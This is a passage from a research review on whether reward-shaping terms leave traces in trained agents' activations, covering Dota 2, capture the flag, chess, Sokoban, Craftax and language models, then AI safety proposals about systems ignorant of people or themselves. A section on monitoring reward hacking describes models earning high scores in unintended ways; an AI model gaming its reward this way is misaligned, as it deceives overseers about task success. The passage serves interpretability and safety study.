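| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger computer-controlled troops | 4 | Team |
| Towers, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
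| Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

The training program adjusts these amounts before the agent learns from them. It subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. It also multiplies everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, since heroes grow so powerful that the end of the game would otherwise dominate. Finally, it mixes each hero's reward ρ with the team's average ρ̄:

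r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

In this reward scheme, 1,000 units of gold were worth 6 points at the start of a game and about 1.3 after half an hour. The part that went to the hero who earned the gold also depended on the stage of training, because the share τ rose from 0.3 to 1 as training progressed. A probe for "the size of the gold bonus" would therefore have no single correct value to recover.

Even the sign of a reward term can be misleading. OpenAI wanted its agent to kill enemy heroes, but the term for a kill is −0.6. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn a larger reward, so the total is still positive. Similarly, the term for a last hit is −0.16, but the total is about 0.4. An agent trained on this formula should seek kills. Someone who inferred the reward from its behaviour, or from a direction in its activations that promotes attacks, would probably conclude that the designers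 had added a bonus for killing.

Berner and colleagues modelled the formula loosely on potential-based shaping and note that the theorem's guarantees do not apply. For example, under a potential that rose with a hero's gold, the agent would lose the reward when the hero lost the gold, but OpenAI's agent keeps the reward. The gold term can therefore change which policy is best and could leave a trace in behaviour as well as in activations.

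The health term would make a more distinctive target for a probe. If x is the share of health that a hero has left, its health is worth

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

before the weight of 2. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56 points, while falling from half to nothing costs 1.44. The developers set this curve once and never tuned it. Any good player has to keep track of health and of the danger of dying, but only an agent trained on this formula has a reason to encode this particular curve. The charge for being in the wrong lane is a much worse target, even though it is an obvious designer's preference, because the network receives the lane assignments as an input.

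### Decoding kills, deaths and attacks

The network behind OpenAI Five has a large recurrent layer, called an LSTM, whose state carries information from one step to the next. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), the researchers trained decoders to predict future events from this state. For rewards such as gold and kills, the label at step t was

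y_t = x_t + γy_{t+1}

where x_t is the reward of that type at step t. This is the forecast of a shaping term as defined earlier, except that the decoders discounted the future more steeply than the agent did. Their horizon was two minutes, against 14 minutes for the agent. For events such as the fall of a tower, the label was instead

y_t = max(x_t, γy_{t+1})

which is 1 just before the event and smaller the further away it is. A tower that will fall in one minute gives a label of about 0.61. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so many of the events lay beyond the end of a slice. In those cases, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice stood in for the missing future.

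Raiman and colleagues tested how well decoders predicted attacks on buildings in 1,000 self-play games, using versions of the agent saved at different points in training. Predictions of the agent's own team's attacks were best with version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving up to the last version, 56,000. Decoders on later versions also recognised attacks earlier. The researchers conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the second match against the world champions, for example, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and the team reached it 27 seconds later. By then the decoder also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy's base, but this prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend that tower.

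The evidence for kills and deaths is more limited. It consists of scenes from the same matches, in which the predicted risk of death rises as enemies chase a hero and falls as the hero escapes. The paper gives no accuracy figures for its predictions of kills, deaths or gold.

The decoders were also multilayer networks, not linear probes, so they could have computed some of the answers themselves. For example, a hero with little health and three enemies nearby is likely to die soon, and the agent's input contains both facts. A decoder of the same size trained on the input would have shown how much the LSTM adds. Comparing saved versions of the agent helps somewhat. Every decoder had the same capacity, so the improvement must come from the agent. But a better player also carries out its attacks more reliably, which makes them easier to predict.

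Training directly encouraged the network to encode one of the predictions, the probability of winning. Berner and colleagues mention that the decoder for this prediction sent a weak training signal back into the LSTM, "for historical reasons". The decoders for attacks on buildings sent no such signal, so they are the better test of what reinforcement learning produced.

These results do not separate the effect of shaping from the effect of learning to win, because the decoders ran only on shaped agents. OpenAI did train an agent without shaping in a small experiment, rewarding only the final result. It learned far more slowly than its shaped counterpart but reached a skill rating of 155, against about 100 for a hand-written program. It played less well early in games but learned to coordinate fights near the end. Running the same decoders on both agents would have given a rough estimate of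 leakage, though not an exact one, because the unshaped agent had a planning horizon of an hour and the shaped one a horizon of three minutes.

Comparing shaped and unshaped agents would be more informative for some events than for others. A team has to destroy towers to win, so an unshaped agent also needs to anticipate attacks on them. Couriers and denies affect winning less directly. If only the shaped agent encoded the danger to its courier, the −2 reward for losing a courier would be a plausible reason.

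### Thirteen events in capture the flag

In capture the flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The dropped flag is "stray" until someone touches it. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play this game from the picture on the screen. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, so the researchers added rewards for thirteen events and tried two ways of choosing the amounts.

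The simpler way used the default points of the video game Quake III Arena. The other let the amounts evolve. Thirty agents trained side by side, each with its own reward weights, which started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. From time to time, the training program compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network and reward weights, and each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent. The table shows the Quake points for each event, with the sign of the corresponding evolved weight in brackets:

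| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By the opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | 6 (+) | 5 (+) | 0 (−) |
| Picking up a flag | 1 (+) | 0 (+) | 0 (−) |
| Returning a flag | 1 (+) | 0 (+) | 0 (−) |
| Tagging a player who has a flag | 2 (+) | Not included | 0 (−), if they tag the agent |
| Tagging a player without a flag | 1 (+) | Not included | 0 (−), if they tag the agent |

The Quake scheme has no penalties, while the evolved scheme has five. The researchers chose the evolved scheme's signs, and evolution could not reverse them, because changing a number by 20 per cent never takes it past zero. If an evolved agent encoded being tagged as bad, the sign could come from the researchers' choice, but the size would come from a selection process that favoured winning. The sizes also kept changing. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents'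 flag, which later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

To find out what the best agent encoded, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the answer from the agent's recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on separate episodes. For the feature "both flags are stray", the AUC was 91 per cent for the best agent and 70 per cent for what the main text calls the self-play baseline.

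The supplement identifies the baseline in this comparison as the self-play agent with reward shaping, which trained on the Quake points, so the comparison is not between a shaped agent and an unshaped one. The better agent differed from the baseline in that it had evolved rewards, it trained in a varied population instead of against copies of itself, and its network had an external memory and two recurrent layers running at different speeds.

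The rewards may have contributed to the 21-point gap. The Quake scheme doesn't penalize an agent for being tagged and dropping the flag, whereas the evolved scheme started with a penalty for this. Memory could explain the gap at least as well. An agent often can't see either flag, so it has to remember where they were, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that the better agent encoded past events particularly well.

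They also trained two agents that would have isolated the effect of the rewards. Both trained in a population and had the same simpler network, but one used the Quake points as rewards and the other used evolved weights. The rewards clearly affected how they played. In a version of the game without opponents, teams of the first agent scored 14 flags per match and teams of the second scored 23. The published probe results include neither agent. Comparing the two would still have required checkpoints of equal skill, since the agent with evolved rewards played better.

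Probe results for the best agent are also harder to interpret than for most agents. Its network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so a probe for "I have just picked up the flag" could succeed by detecting the reward for doing so. All of the agents had an additional loss for predicting reward from three successive observations, which directly trained them to recognise the situations that lead to rewarded events. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that nobody explicitly trained the agents to model facts about the game, and that this knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning.

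The researchers also found single activations that each tracked one fact. One was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many activations after 45,000 games, but by about 200,000 games one activation was enough to tell whether the teammate had the flag. The final agent had four of these single-fact activations, and the agent with Quake points appeared to have two. The evolved reward may explain the activation for a teammate holding the flag, since a teammate's pick-up earns nothing under the Quake scheme, but the agents' different networks and training partners could also explain it.

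### Chess concepts without shaping

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. One output of its network predicts the result of the game, and the other learns to favour moves that rank highly in a search through 800 simulated continuations. It received no reward for winning pieces or protecting its king. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless probed the network for many ideas that human players use.

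McGrath and colleagues' most useful source of probe targets was Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that judges positions with a hand-written formula. The formula adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. The researchers used these scores as targets, along with 116 concepts they defined themselves, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, penalising its weights so that most became zero. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to the network's input and to random targets.

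Probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the input. For Stockfish's total score, the R² was very low early in training but exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probe accuracy on whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose through the whole depth of the network. A second training run gave very similar results. Probes did poorly on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, and other concepts were trivial to read from the input.

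Shaping is hard to detect from a probe's score alone. Stockfish's formula assigns a number to every position, so a designer could use it as a potential Φ and reward a chess agent for improving its score. If a probe then predicted Φ from the agent's activations with an R² of 0.75, that would not be strong evidence that the formula had left a trace, because AlphaZero gives the same result without any shaping. Stockfish and AlphaZero both estimate which side is winning, so their evaluations should be similar. The better a designer understands a task, the more likely it is that a capable agent would learn the same things without shaping.

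Errors in a designer's shaping formula are better evidence of shaping than the things it gets right. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's network, then looked at the positions where its errors were largest. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions occur in the middle of an exchange of queens. Misjudging them does little harm in Stockfish, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture. If probes on a chess agent shaped with Stockfish's formula reproduced these misjudgements, and probes on an unshaped twin did not, it would be hard to explain the difference without the formula.

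The same paper uses linear regression to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from human concepts. Early in training, material explained most of the estimate, while king safety and mobility became important only much later. AlphaZero's reward depended only on the result, so the regression weights show which concepts help to predict the result. Probing a critic can therefore mislead, because a list of these weights looks much like a list of shaping terms.

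Probing results also depend on the layer. In well-trained networks, probes predicted the difference in piece counts and the score for threats best from early layers, and their accuracy fell sharply in later ones. The network may use these quantities for later calculations and then discard them, or encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer for shaping terms could therefore miss such variables.

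McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and they did not edit the activations to check. This matters less here than it would for explaining how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because a false positive in an agent trained without reward shaping is a reason to be cautious about probes, whatever its cause.

### Box rewards and a step penalty in Sokoban

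The two Sokoban agents introduced earlier, from 2024 and 2025, lie between these extremes. Each received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 point for pushing it off again, and received 10 points for finishing the level. Bush and colleagues also subtracted 0.01 for every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues subtracted 0.1. The agents differed in other respects, including the form of their input, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the tenfold difference in step penalty.

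The box rewards are close to potential-based shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. The rewards for pushing a box onto a target and off again cancel out, and every solution of a level collects a net 4 points. The match is only approximate because Bush and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97. At the start of the level, a point for a box placed at step 10 is worth 0.74 and a point at step 20 is worth 0.54, so the agent gains 0.19 by placing the box at the earlier step. A true potential-based term would cancel this gain by subtracting 0.03 for each further step the box stayed on its target.

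This small incentive to place boxes early may have affected the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues studied levels that their agent failed at normal speed but solved when made to wait six steps first. Without the wait, it placed its first box about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution. They attribute the early placement to an unfinished plan, and the benefit of waiting supports this explanation. The box reward could still have contributed, and training an otherwise identical agent with the exact potential-based term would show how much.

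The step penalty is constant, so, as with the maze, there is no variable to probe for. By the earlier calculation, a penalty of 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.97 is equivalent to about 0.32 extra points for ending the episode, which is small compared with the 11 points for the final push. A penalty of 0.1 would add 3.2 points. Neither team describes a probe for the penalty or for a forecast of it. Taufeeque and colleagues did look for the values of competing plans and found none. This is their main reason for doubting, with low confidence, that the agent compares several plans before choosing.

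The probes did decode future movements. Bush and colleagues probed each square for the agent's next approach, as described earlier, and for the direction in which a box would next leave it. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged over the four directions and "never". The activations come from the second of three layers.

| Source of the prediction | Probe sees one square | Probe sees a 3-by-3 patch |
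|---|---|---|
| Box direction, from activations | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Box direction, from the board | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Agent direction, from activations | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent direction, from the board | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The researchers repeated their route-editing test on boxes. The edits led the agent to push a box along the longer of two routes in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits of similar size. In the researchers' examples, the edit also changed the probes' readings elsewhere on the board, which then traced the longer route. The agent seems to have formed a new plan around the edited squares.

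These plans concern the events that earn the box rewards. But the task itself also requires putting boxes on targets, just as winning Dota 2 requires destroying towers, so an agent rewarded only for finishing would need to plan the same pushes. Neither team trained such an agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran one experiment that varied a penalty in small increments. They had noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step carried a penalty of 0.1. They suspected that it was gaining time to compute. To test this, they trained new agents that could also stand still, with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 per step, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so. The total number of steps they spent circling and waiting stayed about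 the same, and they solved between 60 and 70 per cent of the levels.

This comparison has the graded design that a test for leakage needs, with the same task, several known penalties and three seeds for each penalty. The published comparison covers behaviour, so a natural next step would be to probe the agents for how long they are about to wait, using one shared set of recorded levels, and check whether the results vary with the penalty.

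The circling also shows why inferring a reward from behaviour is risky. The agent was penalised for taking time, but it circled because the extra thinking was worth more than the penalty. An observer who saw only the circling might reasonably conclude that there was no such penalty. When the agent began to circle, the plan decoded by the probes had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at similar moments when it was not circling, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent also circles until time runs out when a level has become impossible to solve. In that case, the penalty gives it no reason to do anything else, because no action can end the episode sooner.

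### Transplanting weights in Craftax

A trace can exist in a network's weights even if probes find none in its activations. Researchers looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a Minecraft-style survival game. Their probes for the agent's goal did no better than a baseline that used the raw observation, so they provided no evidence that the network had added any information about the goal. The researchers also transplanted weights into the original agent from agents they had fine-tuned on other rewards. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights changed the original agent's behaviour.

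Transplanting at most 1 per cent of the weights was therefore enough to pass on some effect of a different reward. Those weights need not store a goal, since they might change a habit, such as which objects the agent approaches, without any part of the network representing one. Fine-tuning also changes weights for reasons unrelated to the new reward, so the effect needs comparing with that of a transplant from an agent fine-tuned for equally long on the original reward.

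The method would suit the lava maze well. A researcher could continue training two copies of a trained agent, one with the lava penalty and one without it, then transplant weights from each copy into the original. If a small set of weights from the first copy made the original avoid lava, and the same set from the second copy did not, the researcher would have located a trace of the penalty without first guessing which variable to probe for.

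## Decoding the feedback signal in language models

Few of the maze and game studies included a comparison network trained without the reward term being studied. Language model training already produces a partial comparison, because developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of human text, then fine-tune it with feedback on its answers. Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves know the exact feedback for any output and can compare the fine-tuned model with the base model.

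However, the base model lacks all of the fine-tuning, including any new topics and answer formats, so it is not a matched unshaped agent. Comparing it with the finished model measures the effect of the whole fine-tuning process rather than the effect of one shaping term.

### Recovering a word-by-word reward

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to read the feedback back from a model's activations. In their main experiment, PPO trained three small models to continue film reviews in positive language. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive):

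R(text) = ⅕ × (sum of the ratings of its words), limited to the range from −10 to +10

"Great" has a rating of 3.1 and "marvelous" has a rating of 2.9, so a text with both words and no other rated words receives a reward of 1.2. Each word on the list in effect adds a small bonus or penalty of known size.

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to re-express the activations from the five layers whose weights had changed most. These networks represent each activation pattern using a small number of active features. The researchers then built sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The probe's target for "great" was the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay", and its target for "awful" was the negative of the distance between the activations for "awful" and "okay". They trained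 the probe, a linear regression, to predict these targets from the activations, then compared its rescaled predictions with the VADER ratings.

The size of each probe target came from the activations and its sign from the researchers, so the targets never included the reward. A large distance shows that the network treats two words differently, possibly for reasons unrelated to feedback.

| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | p-value | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
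|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Untrained regression | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

The rank correlation is the share of word pairs that the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Even the best result, 0.093, means that the probe ordered only about 55 per cent of pairs correctly. The probe's sign predictions look much better, but if positive and negative words were about equally common in the test, signs this accurate should have produced a much higher correlation. The two measurements probably used different words, or a very unbalanced set.

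In two further tasks, the models learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one task the preferred answer was the more helpful and harmless one, and in the other it was the more toxic one. Probes now only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. However, the positive and negative texts were rewrites that differed in how harmful they were, so a probe that recognised toxic language would do very well whatever feedback the model had received. For the models trained towards toxicity, the researchers swapped the labels and accuracy was almost the same (99.8 to 99.9 per cent, against 99.9 to 100), so the probe's sign reflects only the labelling, as it did with lava.

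To check their probes, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the autoencoder features and judge which were relevant to the fine-tuning task. In texts that the probes rated as strongly positive, the relevant features were active two to five times as often as the average feature. Setting the relevant features to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. The paper doesn't report zeroing random features for comparison, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the models.

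Running the same probes on the base models would have been a more useful check. The paper's closest equivalent compares feature descriptions for the base Pythia-70m and a version trained with a different sentiment reward. Of 50 features sampled from the fine-tuned model, 21 had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the base model. Marks and colleagues point out that the text used to describe the features consisted of film reviews, which would make many features look like film features. Even so, the base count suggests that much of what the probes relied on was there before any feedback.

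### Subtracting the base model

Later work compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs both on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference between their activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and finds the words this average most resembles. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking yielded "Culinary", and one that had learned to favour cats from lists of numbers yielded "cat", though the texts had nothing to do with either subject. With this information, a language model acting as investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only question the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better.

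This method doesn't require guessing which variable to probe for, which would be a great advantage in looking for an unknown shaping term. But it may work only when the training data is very uniform. The paper suggests that the traces may be a form of overfitting to data on a single subject, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them. Its models also learned from selected texts, not from a reward.

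Reinforcement learning can change a model's activations much less than training it to imitate another model's answers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for models trained by imitation. The paper rightly draws no conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from these four cases, and the activations may differ more on problems like those used in training. Still, these results suggest that a single shaping term could leave a very faint trace in a language model.

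### Value neurons and prediction errors

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched language models for an estimate of future reward and for a signal that tracks δ, the critic's prediction error.

Xu and colleagues began by training a probe much as one would train a critic. The model answered mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe, a small nonlinear network, learned to predict the reward from one layer's activations as the model wrote its answer. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights. It predicted the reward about as well with less than 1 per cent of the inputs left. They call these remaining activations "value neurons".

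Before the model starts to answer, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across four models and two sets of questions, their average AUC was 0.67. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons because it uses the best number of neurons for each case. Once the answer is complete, the AUC is mostly above 0.8.

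Removing the value neurons had a dramatic effect. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which normally solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test:

| Layer edited | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons from a next-word probe removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
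| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests, but barely changed it on two tests of factual recall. The researchers suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, but they call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that simply have large activations. Damage that accumulates over a long answer could also explain the pattern, since a factual answer takes a few words and a mathematical one takes many steps. The experiment shows that performance depends on these activations, but not that the model uses them as estimates of success. A more convincing test would be to raise or lower the estimate slightly and check whether the model abandons good lines of reasoning or persists with bad ones.

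To calculate the prediction errors, Xu and colleagues stopped each answer after every paragraph and had the model finish it several times from that point. They used the share of correct endings as an estimate of the value V there, and the discounted change in V from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error δ.

A second probe learned to predict δ from the activations, and again needed only a small share of them. The researchers call the neurons in this share "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. In their examples, one such neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The general relationship is weaker than these examples suggest, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 between predicted and estimated δ, measured only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

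Using the probe to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choice. But δ here measures whether a paragraph improved the model's chances of success, and a reader who follows the argument could judge that without ever having been rewarded.

Value neurons appeared without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a base model and on two models derived from it by reinforcement learning, then selected the top 1 per cent of neurons in each. The base model shared about 44 per cent of its value neurons with one derived model and 45 per cent with the other, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. The two derived models shared only about 38 per cent with each other.

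One of the two models belongs to the same SimpleRL-Zoo series as the models whose activations had barely changed. If it changed as little, the overlap with the base model was almost guaranteed, and an overlap of only 44 per cent would mostly reflect unstable neuron selection. The result is therefore good evidence that base models already encode their chances of success, but weak evidence about how heavier reinforcement learning would affect that encoding.

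### Models fine-tuned on reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend, such as by filling an essay with the keywords a grader counts. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three language models on examples of reward hacking and trained control versions on ordinary instructions. An appendix names a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the rest of the paper describes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The reported comparison does not use a reward formula.

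The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two versions of each model using autoencoder features from the last four layers. They then applied it to models that were not used to train it, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent reward-hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of such examples, though it levelled off in one model family. The classifications also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixtures.

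The graded mixtures are useful, but the two training sets differ in more than reward hacking. They come from different collections, with different subjects and styles, and a classifier could detect any of these differences. The models also wrote their own answers during the test, so the activations partly reflect what each model wrote. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on honest answers to the same prompts as the reward-hacking examples, with every model then given the same fixed set of texts.

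*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* finds that newly fitted linear probes can usually still detect a concept after training has penalised it, so training can suppress a behaviour without removing its representation.

### What pretraining already supplies

Pretraining exposes a language model to text about lava, danger, exams, graders and rewards before any fine-tuning begins, whereas a maze agent starts from random weights with no information about lava. A probe for "a grader would mark this down" could succeed on a base model because human text includes a lot of marked work. The same probe result is therefore weaker evidence of leakage in a language model than in an agent trained from scratch.

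The closer a shaping term is to common opinion, the less a probe can show that a model learned it from the reward. For example, VADER's ratings are people's judgements of words, so a model that has learned how people use "great" and "awful" can predict those ratings without receiving any reward.

The maze study in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* suggests what reward can add to such a model. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical assessment of this and similar work, the squares of the maze were emojis chosen to have no good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward, another a punishment, and the third a very small penalty. Before training, the activation patterns for paths ending on the rewarded and punished emojis did not line up with those for positive and negative emotions. After training they did, but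 only loosely, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the reward-punishment axis and the emotion axis.

The maze training had connected two arbitrary emoji to a good–bad axis that the model already had. Williams argues that the evidence leaves open whether this axis resembles pleasure and displeasure or something closer to preferences or value judgements. For detecting shaping, the connection matters more than the nature of the axis. Nothing in the base model favours one emoji over the other, so the connection is a trace of training. It need not be a trace of reward in particular, because the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

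Arbitrary rewards would also make Marks and colleagues' experiment much more informative. A researcher could give every word on the VADER list a random rating, fine-tune a model on the resulting reward, then fit a probe to the ratings of half the words and test it on the other half. On the base model, the probe could do no better than chance, however much the model knows about language, because the ratings of one half are unrelated to those of the other. If the probe beats chance on the fine-tuned model, the model must have learned the ratings in training. A second model trained on a different random list would serve as a control, since a probe for the first list should fail on it.

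The test would work best for words that the model writes often. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for rarer words, which their models had fewer chances to learn about. The baseline would also have to include the model's word probabilities, because training on the random list makes highly rated words more likely. A probe could succeed by detecting those higher probabilities even if the network encodes nothing else about the ratings.

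## From a decodable variable to knowledge of a designer

If a probe could predict the random word ratings, that would show that the fine-tuned model had learned from its reward which words score well, but not that it had learned that a person drew up the list. Whether a model learns the second fact matters for proposals to make AI systems safer by keeping them ignorant of people or of themselves. Such ignorance will be hard to preserve if a system learns about its makers from ordinary reward shaping.

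### Systems that lack a model of people or of themselves

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do not model humans. Its main concern is models of human judgment, such as an accurate predictor of which outcomes people approve of. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and people inspect the design. If the system has a model of what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the system may have fitted the design to the inspectors. A human model also makes programming errors more dangerous. A sign error in the objective does less harm in a system that solves puzzles than in one whose objective refers to what people want. A system that predicts people well would also need little change to become one that manipulates them.

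Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes a different kind of ignorance, in which a system's model of the world contains no entity marked as the system itself. The system would learn this model by predicting missing pieces of data, perhaps from the whole internet, and people would question the model. If the system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not conclude "that is me". Byrnes expects such a system to have no basis for deceiving people or protecting itself. It would still know a great deal about people, including its designers, so it would fail Kumar and Garrabrant's test.

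The maze agent fails Byrnes's test with or without a lava penalty. His standard example of a self-aware system is a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, because such an agent represents its own actions in a special way, and he considers his proposal incompatible with reinforcement learning. The argument about shaping therefore applies mainly to systems that are supposed to know little about people.

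### Four premises

The argument that shaping undermines a system's ignorance of its makers needs four premises:

1. The shaping term changes the network's weights.
2. The change carries information about the designer's beliefs or wishes.
3. That information is available to the system, and not only to an outside analyst.
4. The system can interpret the information as evidence of a designer.

The lava penalty meets the first premise in almost any training run where the agent comes near lava. It also meets the second, though it may not carry much information about its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant accept a general version of this premise, observing that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. How much a penalty reveals depends on how closely designers' formulas follow their beliefs. Suppose half of all designers believe that lava is dangerous. Of these,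 80 per cent add the penalty, but so do 20 per cent of the others, perhaps because they copied someone else's code. Suppose also that a classifier can tell from a network, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether its reward included the penalty. As calculated earlier, its guess gives about 0.53 bits about the formula. The guess matches the designer's belief in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of cases, which gives only 0.17 bits about the belief. Even a perfect classifier would give only 0.28 bits. Inferring beliefs also requires knowing the 80 and 20 per cent figures, which are facts about designers and can't be found in any maze.

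The problem with the argument is its third premise. The maze agent cannot inspect its own weights or run an otherwise identical agent trained without the penalty. Part of the trace is available to it, in the sense that a "lava" pattern in its activations may affect its route. But leakage is a difference between shaped and unshaped networks, and the agent has no unshaped network to compare itself with. A linguist can often tell from people's vowels where they grew up, having heard speakers from many places. People who have only ever heard their own accent can't do this, even though their speech contains the same information.

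Suppose the agent could at least notice that it avoids lava. This is evidence of a penalty only if agents trained without one avoid lava less often. Those agents mostly avoid it too, because lava ends the episode. If 95 per cent of penalised agents and 90 per cent of unpenalised agents keep clear of lava, an agent that began with even odds should raise its estimate of a penalty from 50 to 51 per cent. If the lava were harmless and only 10 per cent of unpenalised agents kept clear, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. To make either calculation, the agent needs the idea that training used a reward formula, and to infer a designer it also needs the idea that a person chose the formula. Nothing in the mazes supplies these ideas. The agent can encode "lava is bad", in the sense that the pattern turns it away from lava, without any notion that someone decided this. The analyst supplies the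 label "lava", the comparison agents and the concept of a designer.

The argument therefore fails for an ordinary maze agent. One serious reply is that a second system that knows how people train agents could read the agent's weights. The other is that the agent could have a model of its own training.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, the weights of four small game-playing networks as text. Each network had learned its game through reinforcement learning with PPO. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra correctly named all four games without tools or a list of candidates.

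Two replications the same month added repeated attempts and controls. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on the original networks. Kundu trained new networks and showed them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, the networks played Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen image. In another, they learned four classic control tasks, and Kundu added unused inputs and actions so that every network had the same shape.

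| Networks | Reader | Correct answers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
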